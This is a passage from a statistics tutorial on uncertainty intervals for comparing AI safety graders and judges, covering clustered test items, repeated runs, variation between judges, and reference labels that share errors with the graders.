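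Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that the permutation test can also be much more powerful than the delta method. For the two classifiers described above, with 250 items, 100 of them positive, the permutation test detected the difference in 85.0% of runs, compared with 61.2% for a delta-method test by Takahashi and colleagues. With 100 items, 40 of them positive, the rates were 44.6% and 22.2%. In another scenario, where the classifiers differed only in recall, the two tests performed about equally well.

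The gap arises because Hsu and colleagues set the covariance in the delta-method test to zero, which a properly paired analysis would not do. The classifiers in these simulations make independent mistakes, but they label the same items and so face the same class mix. The simulations also fix the number of positive items, while the delta-method variance allows that number to vary randomly and separately for each classifier. In a paired analysis, the covariance term cancels most of this variation. Without that term, the standard error of the difference in F1 at 250 items is 0.048 instead of the correct 0.035. Using 0.035 raises the expected power of the delta-method test to about 86%, which matches the permutation test.

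## What if items are related, or the same judges are used again and again?

The interval of 0.052 to 0.172 for the difference between graders A and B assumes that the 400 items are independent. Using a single model to produce all 400 of A's labels does not invalidate the interval, even though any quirk of that model, such as leniency on medical questions, affects many labels at once.

### When reuse is harmless

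In the multinomial model, every item has the same cell probabilities π_ijk, regardless of the labels earlier items received. Each item's triple of labels is therefore an independent draw, however many items a grader scores. The cell probabilities already include the effect of A's leniency on medical questions. If the sample happens to contain too many medical questions, A's estimated score will be off, and the standard error accounts for that.

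The same goes for a person or model that supplies all the reference labels, as long as readers take the MCC to measure agreement with that source, not whether the source is right.

If an evaluator puts 20 items into one prompt to save money, the grader's answer on one item can affect its answer on the next, and the 20 labels are no longer independent. Items are also often related because they share a source. The model covers only claims about A and B themselves. A claim about language-model graders in general treats A as one draw from a population of graders, and 400 items provide very little information about that population.

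### Quotas for each class

Test builders often decide in advance how many items of each class to include, for example 200 safe, 100 borderline and 100 harmful. The items within a class can still be independent draws, but the class counts no longer vary from sample to sample. The variance should then leave out the part that comes from a varying class mix:

$$\text{Var}\approx\frac1n\sum_k b_k s_k^2,$$

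where b_k is the share of items in reference class k and s_k² is the variance of the item contributions within that class. For a paired comparison, the contributions are the differences u − v between A's and B's.

Working within classes makes almost no difference for A and B, because the average of u − v is similar in all three classes. It is 0.248 for safe items, 0.264 for borderline ones and 0.225 for harmful ones. The paired variance falls by only 0.05%, and the interval stays the same to three decimals.

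Quotas can matter more for a single score. They reduce the variance of A's score by 1%, but in scenario 3 of Tamura and colleagues' simulations, where the grader finds only a third of the rare class, they reduce the variance of R_K by 18% and the standard error for 100 items from 0.079 to 0.072. The variance within classes never exceeds the total variance, so an evaluator who ignores quotas and uses the ordinary formula can only err by making the interval too wide. The excess width is slight, and a much smaller problem than the ones below.

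### Several wordings of one request

Safety tests often include the same request in several wordings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured whether further training had made models less safe. Two of the test sets, one on self-interest and one on accepting human oversight, each had 180 prompts, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions. Answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be alike, so Kaplan treated the question as the independent unit and resampled whole questions when calculating uncertainty.

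Suppose A and B's 400 items were really 100 harmless or harmful requests, each in four wordings. If A recognises a disguised request that B misses, the same thing will probably happen in some of the other wordings. The four items then carry less information than four unrelated ones. Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. If every cluster has m items and ρ is the correlation between the paired contributions of two items in the same cluster, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect:

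$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With a correlation of 0.5 and four wordings, the design effect is 2.5, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.5, from 0.030 to 0.048.

| Correlation between wordings | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent items | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 0.052 to 0.172 |
| 0.28 | 1.84 | 217 | 0.031 to 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 160 | 0.018 to 0.206 |
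| 1 | 4 | 100 | −0.007 to 0.231 |

An evaluator who ignored the clusters would report the interval in the top row in every case. With a correlation of 0.5, that interval would contain the true difference about 78% of the time instead of 95%, and with a correlation of 1, about 67% of the time.

The correlation that matters is between the differences u − v, not between the labels. All four wordings of a harmful request have the same reference label, but this alone gives a correlation of only about 0.0005, for the same reason that quotas make little difference. A request that both graders always get right, or both always get wrong, also adds very little. The correlation comes from requests where the same grader is right and the other wrong on several wordings. In the extreme case, the 60 items that only one grader got right would be all four wordings of 15 requests.

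Miller's results show roughly how large such correlations are in practice. The closest parallel is MGSM, a test with 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error for one model's accuracy was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, it was 3.05, so the ordinary interval was less than a third as wide as it should have been.

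These ratios are for single scores. If the same requests are hard for both graders, part of that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between them, and the correlation could be lower than 0.28. It could also be higher, for example if B misses one kind of disguise that A catches. Determining which is the case requires the paired labels.

Extra wordings of each request still add information, but the gains shrink quickly. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 requests are worth 100 independent items with one wording each, 160 with four, and 178 with eight. They can never be worth more than 200, however many wordings are used.

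The best mix of requests and rewordings depends on whether the evaluator most needs to limit the number of items or the experts' labeling time. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 1,166 independent items. With four wordings of each request and a correlation of 0.5, it takes 2.5 times as many items (2,915) but only 729 requests. If rewording never changes the right answer, experts label each request only once, so the four-wording test takes less of their time.

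### Adding up before squaring

In practice, an evaluator doesn't need to know the correlation, or have clusters of equal size. The remedy is a small change to the paired calculation. Let e_i be item i's value of u − v, minus the average over all items. The ordinary standard error squares every e_i and then adds up the squares. The clustered one first adds up the e_i within each cluster g and then squares the totals:

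$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g}e_i\Big)^2}.$$

In A and B's data, e_i is about 1.4 for a safe item that only A got right. If this happens in all four wordings of a request, the cluster total is 5.6 and its square is 31.4, whereas squaring the items separately and adding them gives only 7.8. If only A is right on two wordings and only B is right on the other two, where e_i is about −1.6, the total is −0.4 and its square is 0.16, compared with 9.0 when the items are treated separately. Clustering can therefore decrease the variance as well as increase it, though an increase is far more common.

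Miller gives the same formula for differences in average scores. The formula requires only one addition to the usual data, a column recording which request each item came from. The clustered standard error can then replace the ordinary one in any of the delta-method intervals. A bootstrap should resample whole requests, and a permutation test should swap A's and B's labels on all wordings of a request together.

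Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, prove that this works in large samples for any smooth function of the cell shares, including the difference between two classifiers on the same items. The proof covers R_K and macro MCC, but they simulated MCC only with two classes. Their three-class simulations included only accuracy and macro-averaged F1, so they don't show whether the clustered interval for R_K has the right coverage in small samples.

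Their two-class results for MCC show what can go wrong. They created 2,000 data sets per setting, with between 100 and 300 items in each cluster. In some settings every pair of items in a cluster was equally related. In others, the resemblance faded with the distance between them. These are coverage rates for 95% intervals, all with strong dependence:

| Positive items | Clusters | Resemblance within clusters | Clustered interval | Ordinary interval |
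|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50 | equal | 94.0% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 50 | fading | 93.2% | 82.6% |
| 20% | 25 | equal | 86.7% | 26.5% |
| 1% | 25 | equal | 43.2% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 200 | equal | 81.8% | 19.8% |

The ordinary interval does so badly because the clusters are huge. Having four wordings per request would reduce its coverage much less. The clustered interval needs many clusters, not just many items. In the fourth row, each data set has about 5,000 items, yet the clustered interval misses the true MCC more than half the time. About 50 of those items are positive, and with such strong dependence most of them probably fall into a few clusters.

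When there are few clusters, replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution helps. For 25 clusters, that value is 2.06, which widens the interval by only 5%, too little to fix the worst cases in the table. Hong and colleagues also suggest small-sample corrections or a cluster bootstrap.

Accounting for related items can change a test's conclusion. Hong and colleagues tested a program that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors. Its macro F1 was 0.774 on data from 25 people, and they asked whether the true value was above 0.755. Treating every recording as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001, while clustering by person gave a standard error of 0.020 and a p-value of 0.18.

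### Turns of one conversation

A grader that monitors chatbots may label every turn of a conversation. Those turns share a topic, a user and often an attack strategy, so the conversation is the natural cluster.

Turns in a conversation may be less alike the further apart they are. Suppose the 400 items were 100 conversations of four turns, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring turns, 0.25 between turns two apart and 0.125 between the first and the last. The design effect would be 2.06, and the interval for A minus B would be 0.026 to 0.198, slightly narrower than with four equally related wordings.

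The gap between the two patterns grows with conversation length. At 40 turns, the design effect is 2.9 under the fading pattern and 20.5 under an equal correlation of 0.5 between all turns. Assuming the fading pattern is risky because a grader's mistake can last for the whole conversation, for example if a user sets up a fictional story in the first turn and the grader treats everything after it as harmless fiction. The clustered formula is valid under either pattern, so it doesn't require choosing between them.

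The cluster should be the largest unit that the evaluator drew independently. If some users contributed several conversations, that unit is the user.

Conversations also differ in length, and harmful ones may run longer. Hong and colleagues' proof excludes any such link between length and harm by assuming that every item has the same cell probabilities, whatever its cluster. The formula still works if the conversations are random draws, but the score then gives every turn equal weight, so a 40-turn conversation counts ten times as much as a 4-turn one. An evaluator who wants conversations to count equally should give each one the same total weight.

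Some test sets have a structure that no single set of clusters can capture. For example, inserting each of 20 harmful requests into each of 20 jailbreak templates, which are standard texts meant to get around a model's safeguards, makes 400 items. Each item shares its template with 19 others and its request with a different 19. Clustering by template misses the links between items that share a request, and vice versa.

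Hong and colleagues' method does not cover this case, but they suggest multi-way clustering as a possible extension. The usual version adds the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by request, then subtracts the ordinary variance, which the sum counts twice. With only 20 templates and 20 requests, the result would be rough.

### Repeated runs are not new items

If an evaluator runs A and B five times each on the 400 items to average out run-to-run variation, there are 2,000 pairs of labels. Putting them all in one table is a reasonable way to estimate the scores, but it is a mistake to calculate the standard error as if they came from 2,000 different items.

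Counting repeated runs as separate items causes the most error when the graders give each item the same label on every run. The four extra runs then add no information, but the standard error shrinks by a factor of √5 and the interval becomes 0.085 to 0.139. An interval of that width would contain the true difference only about 62% of the time. Averaging each item's contributions over its runs before computing the standard error gives the correct interval, 0.052 to 0.172.

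When the answers do vary, extra runs help, but only to a limited extent. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and its answers vary at random between runs. Asking each question six times reduces the variance of the average score to 4/9 of its value with one run. Someone who counted the answers as separate questions would calculate 1/6 instead, and their standard error would be 39% too small.

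Temperature controls the randomness of a model's answers. Miller advises against setting it to zero unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. A grader that calls an item harmful on 60% of runs may call it harmful every time at temperature zero. This removes the disagreement between runs but makes the differences between items larger. The grader's MCC may also change, so the evaluator ends up measuring a different grader.

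Some reports make the opposite mistake and count only the variation between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* illustrates this with two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. An interval based on reruns would have zero width, but either score could easily change by five on a different set of 100 questions.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. The leaderboard bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models have intervals that do not overlap. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the model to its tools, all 16 pairs overlapped. Overlap doesn't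 prove that two models are equally good, but the original intervals were clearly too narrow for a claim about tasks outside the test. Messing recommends treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

### From a few judges to judges in general

Suppose A and B are the same language model with two instructions, one detailed and one short, and the paired interval shows that the detailed instruction works better. The data come from only one model, so they can't show that detailed instructions make language models better graders in general.

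Let τ be the standard deviation of the true difference from one model to another. If the evaluator tries both instructions on M models, all scoring the same n items, the variance of the average difference is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{V}{n},$$

where V is the paired variance per item. The second term shrinks as the test grows, but the first contains no n. If τ is 0.05, the standard errors are:

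| Items | 1 model | 5 models | 20 models |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| 4,000 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| 40,000 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

(These figures keep V at 0.3713. Averaging over models would usually make it smaller.)

With one model and 400 items, the interval for the average effect of the instruction would be −0.003 to 0.227. A hundred times as many items would narrow it only to 0.014 to 0.210. Keeping the 400 items and adding four more models would narrow it more.

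The calculation is also optimistic because it treats τ as known. An evaluator can't estimate τ from one model. With five models, the evaluator can estimate it from the spread of the five differences, but the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.8, and with three models it rises to 4.3. Because every model labels the same items, this spread also leaves out much of the uncertainty about the items, so the standard error has to include both the between-model term and the item term.

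Messing measured these components in AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three AI judges rated 141 answers from four chatbots as safe or unsafe, and Messing varied the wording of the judges' prompt. These were the largest shares of the variance in the average rating:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---:|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
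| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Prompt wordings affecting judges differently | 12.4% |

The three components that involve judges add up to 73%. This total stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out, so no single unusual judge was responsible. In this application and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide.

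These shares are for an average safety rating, and they don't carry over directly to a difference between two MCCs. If one judge is stricter than the others under both instructions, much of its strictness cancels out when the evaluator compares the instructions. The last row of the table is more relevant. Changing the prompt's wording had almost no effect on average, with a share below 0.5%, but it affected some judges differently from others. An evaluator who tests only one judge could easily mistake that judge's response to the wording for a general effect.

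Messing also shows that larger samples can make coverage worse. Three AI judges scored 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Each judge used five prompt wordings, and Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. An interval from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 contests, but only 78% with 2,000. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around the result for that one combination rather than the overall average.

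The narrow interval is appropriate if the evaluator only wants to know about that judge and that wording. For example, the ordinary paired interval is right for a developer choosing between two particular graders. Messing's interval allows for new judges, so it is too wide for questions about a fixed panel, where its coverage was 99% to 100%. The evaluator has to decide which claim to make before choosing the formula.

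For claims about judges in general, adding judges is usually the best use of money. Messing estimates that moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs of each would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Extra runs helped little in Messing's data because run-to-run variation, though large for individual items, had already averaged out over many items, prompts, judges and runs, while differences between judges averaged out over only three judges. The small benefit from extra runs seems to conflict with *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which found that variation between runs usually contributes more to the difference between two models than the choice of questions does. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from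 runs was about six times the standard error from the choice of questions when the two models came from the same starting point. But those models were writing code, with one answer per question.

### The skin-lesion study again

Tamura and colleagues' comparison of a neural network with dermatologists has several of these problems. They treat all 2,000 classifications as independent and report a micro MCC difference of 0.080 in the network's favour, with an interval of 0.056 to 0.105.

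The data come from Jinnai, Yamazaki and colleagues (2020), *The Development of a Skin Cancer Classification System for Pigmented Skin Lesions*. They had 666 test images, each from a different patient. To limit each dermatologist's workload, they drew ten tests of 200 images, using nearly every image three times. Ten dermatologists took one test each, and the network took all ten. The 2,000 pairs of answers therefore come from 666 images and ten dermatologists.

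The repetition shows in the network's confusion matrix, where all but two of the counts are multiples of three. The network gave the same answer every time an image was repeated, so its second and third answers add no information. Counting 666 images instead of 2,000 raises the standard error of the network's own micro MCC from 0.009 to 0.016.

The dermatologists cause a different problem. Their 2,000 answers depend on the skill of only ten people, who varied a good deal:

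| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Network, % correct | 90.0 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| Dermatologist, % correct | 84.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 85.5 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Difference | 6.0 | −3.5 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |

The dermatologists' scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. It would have been about 2.9 points if the dermatologists had been equally good and the tests equally hard.

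Neither paper reports an interval with the test as the unit, but these ten differences are enough to calculate one. Their mean is 6.7 points, with a standard error of 1.98. With six classes, a difference in micro MCC is 6/5 of the difference in accuracy, so the MCC difference is 0.080 with a standard error of 0.024. Ten values give nine degrees of freedom, for which the 95% t multiplier is 2.26. The resulting interval is 0.027 to 0.134, more than twice as wide as the published one.

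The network still comes out ahead, but its lead could be as small as half the published lower limit. Jinnai and colleagues also used the test as the unit of analysis when they ran a paired t-test on accuracy. They found a p-value of 0.0081, and the ten differences give the same value.

The variance in the new calculation is about 3.6 times the published variance. With 200 images per test, a correlation of 0.013 between the answers in a test is enough to produce that increase. A correlation this small would be hard to notice in the data, and it would barely increase the variance with four wordings per request, because its effect grows with the size of the cluster.

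The new interval is also rough, because a standard error estimated from ten values is imprecise. This one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.043. Any two tests also share about 44 images on average, so the spread between tests understates the uncertainty from having only 666 images. The interval is therefore probably still too narrow for a claim about dermatologists and patients in general. Correcting this would require each dermatologist's answer to each image, and a method that accounts for images and dermatologists at the same time.

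The per-test figures cover only accuracy, so we can't do the same calculation for R_K. If the standard error of R_K grew by the same factor, the published interval of 0.050 to 0.108 would become roughly 0.015 to 0.143.

In another comparison from the same study, the conclusion depends on whether the unit of analysis is the answer or the test. Ten trainees took the same ten tests and labelled 75.1% of the images correctly, compared with 79.5% for the board-certified dermatologists. If each group's 2,000 answers are treated as independent, the gap is 3.3 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below 0.001. Jinnai and colleagues' paired t-test on the ten tests gives a p-value of 0.070.

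## What if the reference labels come from AI judges that share the graders' errors?

When a language model supplies all the reference labels, the paired interval is still valid for agreement with that model. But most readers want to know how well the graders agree with the truth, and the model's mistakes bias the MCC as an estimate of that agreement. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias.

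### When the reference's mistakes are independent

Take two labels, coded 0 and 1, and write T for the true label, S for the reference label and G for the grader's label. Suppose that among items with the same true label, the reference's mistakes have nothing to do with what the grader said. Let g be the share of unsafe items that the grader flags minus the share of safe items that it flags, and let s be the same difference for the reference. Then

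$$\text{Cov}(G,T)=g\,\text{Var}(T),\qquad \text{Cov}(S,T)=s\,\text{Var}(T),\qquad \text{Cov}(G,S)=gs\,\text{Var}(T).$$

The third covariance is the product of the first two divided by Var(T). Dividing everything by the standard deviations turns the covariances into correlations, which for two labels are MCCs:

$$\text{MCC}(G,S)=\text{MCC}(G,T)\times\text{MCC}(S,T).$$

A grader's measured MCC is its true MCC multiplied by the reference's MCC. If the reference has an MCC of 0.8, graders with true MCCs of 0.85 and 0.72 will score 0.68 and 0.58. Both scores are too low, but the better grader still scores higher.

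With three or more labels, the same rule holds for R_K if the reference errs as if it had replaced a fixed share of the true labels with new ones drawn independently of the old. If such a reference has an R_K of 0.8, grader A's R_K falls from 0.792 to 0.634 and B's from 0.680 to 0.544, so the gap shrinks from 0.112 to 0.090. The standard error stays about the same because A and B still disagree on the same 60 items. Detecting the smaller gap therefore takes roughly one and a half times as many items.

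Other patterns of independent mistakes can change which grader scores higher. Suppose a reference always recognises safe items but randomly labels 30% of borderline items harmful and 30% of harmful items borderline. One grader also makes no mistakes on safe items, but it labels 30 borderline items harmful and 30 harmful items borderline. A second grader labels 25 safe items borderline and 25 borderline items safe, and makes no other mistakes. With the class mix of the 400-item example, their true R_Ks are 0.76 and 0.80, but this reference would give them about 0.66 and 0.59. The second grader's score drops more because its strength is telling borderline items from harmful ones, which the reference often gets wrong.

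### When the reference repeats one grader's mistakes

Suppose a language model similar to B provides the reference labels for the 400 items. It repeats B's wrong label on 22 of the 44 items that only B got wrong, half of each kind of error, and labels everything else correctly. Those 22 items now count as errors for A and as correct for B, so A's matches with the reference fall from 348 to 326 and B's rise from 320 to 342.

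| Mistakes in the reference | A's R_K | B's R_K | A minus B | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.792 | 0.680 | 0.112 | 0.052 to 0.172 |
| Half of the 44 errors that only B made | 0.704 | 0.768 | −0.064 | −0.124 to −0.004 |
| Half of the 36 errors that both made | 0.864 | 0.752 | 0.112 | 0.052 to 0.172 |

In the second row, the worse grader scores higher and the interval excludes zero. With 4,000 items in the same proportions, the interval would be −0.083 to −0.045, which would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The reference labels that cause this are correct on 94.5% of the items and have an R_K of 0.912. If their errors were random replacements, A would have scored 0.72 and B 0.62.

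The third row shows that mistakes shared with both graders distort a comparison much less. Here they raise both scores by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. Kaplan makes a similar argument about measuring a model before and after further training: the judge's biases cancel if they are the same both times, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. For two graders, the errors that matter are those the reference shares with only one of them.

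Fourteen such errors, or 3.5% of the items, are enough to erase A's lead, because A is 28 items ahead and each error changes the difference by two. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows more generally that if a judge agrees with the true scores a share r of the time, its estimate of an accuracy can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two accuracies therefore have to differ by more than 2(1 − r) for their order to be reliable. For a judge that is right 94.5% of the time, that threshold is 0.11. The true accuracy gap between A and B is 0.07, so in the worst case the gap measured against such a reference would be −0.04.

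Dorner and colleagues also prove that a reference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, with two labels, every grader is right wherever the reference is right, and on some other items too. Graders then disagree with the reference only on items it gets wrong and they get right, so more accurate graders agree with it less. If the reference is 90% accurate, a grader that is 92% accurate will agree with it on 98% of items, and one that is 97% accurate will agree on only 93%. Real graders don't fit this pattern exactly, but Dorner and colleagues found that the ranking of the ten best models on a general-knowledge test changed a great deal when Llama 3 70B supplied the reference answers.

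### How common shared errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. When both models were wrong, pairs of more accurate models chose the same answer more often.

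They then used individual models as judges, treating each one's answers on HELM as correct. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and deflated the scores of more accurate ones. A reference model whose accuracy lies between A's and B's could therefore narrow or reverse the measured gap between them, even if it isn't from the same family as either.

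Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a panel of judges solves the problem. Nine language models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the most common choice of 100 people. Kohli scored each judge's labels as right or wrong, and the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39.

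All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. They shared a tendency to see contradictions, which made up 51% of the wrong labels on those items, although only 16.5% of all items were contradictions. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and their shared label was wrong on 29 of them. The panel's majority label was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

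Item ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main cause of this correlation, though it could explain part of it, because the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the judges' errors were only a little less correlated than on the full set.

Other studies have found similar results with different measures. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that judges' scores had an average correlation with each other of 0.49 on HelpSteer 2 and 3, two sets of chatbot answers rated by people, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, whose reference ratings come from GPT-4. They attribute the higher figure partly to the GPT-4 ratings, but the reference ratings aren't used to calculate this correlation. A high correlation also doesn't imply shared errors, since two perfect judges would have a correlation of 1. A second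 correlation is closer to a measure of shared error because it shows whether two judges tend to be near the reference on the same items. It was between 0.45 and 0.53 on both HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges repeated 55.8% of another judge's wrong verdicts on 92 items from HealthBench, a medical test, compared with a baseline of 27.5%.

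None of these tests scored graders of harmful content against an AI reference, so the rate of one-sided shared errors in that setting is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), which tested a panel of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each labelled for toxicity by at least 50 people. Errors were more correlated there than in Kohli's panel, with an average correlation of about 0.58, calculated from the paper's published figures using the formula below.

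### What "two effective votes" means

Kohli summarises the panel as worth 2.18 independent votes. This is the number of judges, k, divided by the design effect, with the judges' votes on an item in place of several wordings of one request:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If all the judges' errors have the same variance, the panel's average error has the same variance as the average error of n_eff independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.13 = 2.18. As the number of judges k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ̄, or about 2.6, so adding judges with the same correlation would never make the panel equivalent to three independent judges.

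The effective number of votes measures redundancy among the judges, not the number of test items. If the panel's majority vote is the reference, the standard error of a grader's MCC still uses n = 1,000, the number of items. It would be wrong to use 242, even though the panel has only 24% of its nominal independence, or 9,000, the total number of votes. A low effective number of votes means that the majority label may be little better than one judge's label, but it doesn't show which of the two graders benefits from the panel's mistakes.

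The number of effective votes also depends on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues asked 32 models to judge sentence pairs from the sources that Kohli used. Counting each answer as right or wrong gave between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. When the target was the full split of human opinion on each item, the panel's average came as close to it as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. A third measure, of how varied the judges' errors are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The first measure is the relevant one when majority labels are the reference for an MCC.

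### Correcting AI labels with human ones

A more reliable remedy is to have people label a random subset of the items and use it to estimate how far the AI labels are off. Dorner and colleagues analyse a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose s is 1 when a grader is right according to a human and 0 otherwise, and s̃ is the same according to the AI reference. With n items labelled by both and N more labelled only by the AI, the corrected accuracy is

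$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j).$$

The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates and removes the bias. This works whatever errors the reference shares with the grader, but it requires a random subset and correct human labels.

The same correction extends to R_K. An evaluator applies it to each cell share of the joint table and puts the corrected shares into the formula. If c is an item's value of u − v with the human label, and c̃ its value with the AI label, the variance of the difference between two graders is approximately

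$$\frac{\text{Var}(\tilde c)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(c-\tilde c)}{n}.$$

The second term doesn't shrink as the evaluator adds AI labels. If the AI labels are poor, it can be so large that the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. A refined version therefore weights the AI labels by how well they track the human ones, so in large samples they never make the estimate less precise.

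Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited AI labels, the refined version multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. No other unbiased method that treats the scores as a black box does better. They also show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the system under test is right, so in that case AI labels can at most double the effective number of human labels.

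Suppose a grader is wrong on 10% of items and the reference is wrong about the grader on 10%. Even if the reference catches all the grader's mistakes, it also flags 10% of items that the grader got right, so only half of the mistakes it reports are real. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the AI labels multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1.8. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on general knowledge and chatbot answers, this factor stayed below two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. The limit of two doesn't apply if judging is much easier than the task, but a grader and an AI reference are usually doing the same task.

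When comparing two graders, the usefulness of AI labels depends on how well they track the difference between the graders. When the reference repeats 22 of B's errors, ρ² for A's accuracy is 0.66, which would make each human label worth up to 2.9 human labels used alone. For the difference in accuracy between A and B, ρ² is 0.09 and the factor is 1.09. If the reference had made the same number of mistakes at random, the factor for the difference would be about 7. AI labels therefore save the least human work when they share one grader's errors, which is also when they are most misleading.

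### Labelling the disagreements

An evaluator can protect the comparison with fewer human labels by asking people to label only the items on which A and B disagree and keeping the AI labels for the rest. Items that A and B label the same add nothing to the difference in accuracy, whatever their true labels are. For accuracy and micro MCC, this method therefore gives the same difference as having people label everything. For R_K it gives an approximation, which is good if the graders use the labels in similar proportions and the AI reference has roughly the right proportion of each class.

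A and B disagree on 60 of the 400 items. These are the standard errors for the difference in R_K, with the reference that repeats 22 of B's errors:

| Human labels | Approximate standard error |
|---|---:|
| 100 random items, no AI labels | 0.061 |
| 100 random items, plus AI labels on the other 300 | 0.059 |
| The 60 items where A and B disagree | 0.031 |
| All 400 items | 0.031 |

The 60 labels are enough to recover the true gap of 0.112. Each grader's own score remains unreliable, because the reference may share errors with both graders on the other 340 items. The labellers shouldn't know which grader gave which label.

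Checking only one grader's apparent failures misses the mistakes that grader shares with the reference labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviewed 1,420 cases where its safety classifier disagreed with benchmark labels. It judged the benchmark wrong in 77% of the cases that the benchmark had labelled harmful and the classifier safe, but in only 3% of the opposite cases, and it reported scores with those labels corrected. Many of the corrections may well be right, but a review like this can only raise the classifier's score, because it covers only items that had counted against the classifier. In the 400-item example, a review of B's 58 apparent failures would find none of the reference's 22 mistakes, because B agrees with the reference on all 22 items.

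### Calibrating the judge's error rates

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for an imperfect judge by estimating its error rates explicitly. They want to certify that a system's failure rate is below some tolerance α. A small human-labelled set gives the judge's true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of correct outputs it flags. A system that fails at exactly the rate α would then be flagged at the rate

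$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

The system passes if the judge flags clearly less than that on a large set. "Clearly" has to allow for three sources of error, namely the large sample and the two estimated rates. With n_J items in the large set and n_1 failures and n_0 correct outputs in the small one, the variance is

$$\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}.$$

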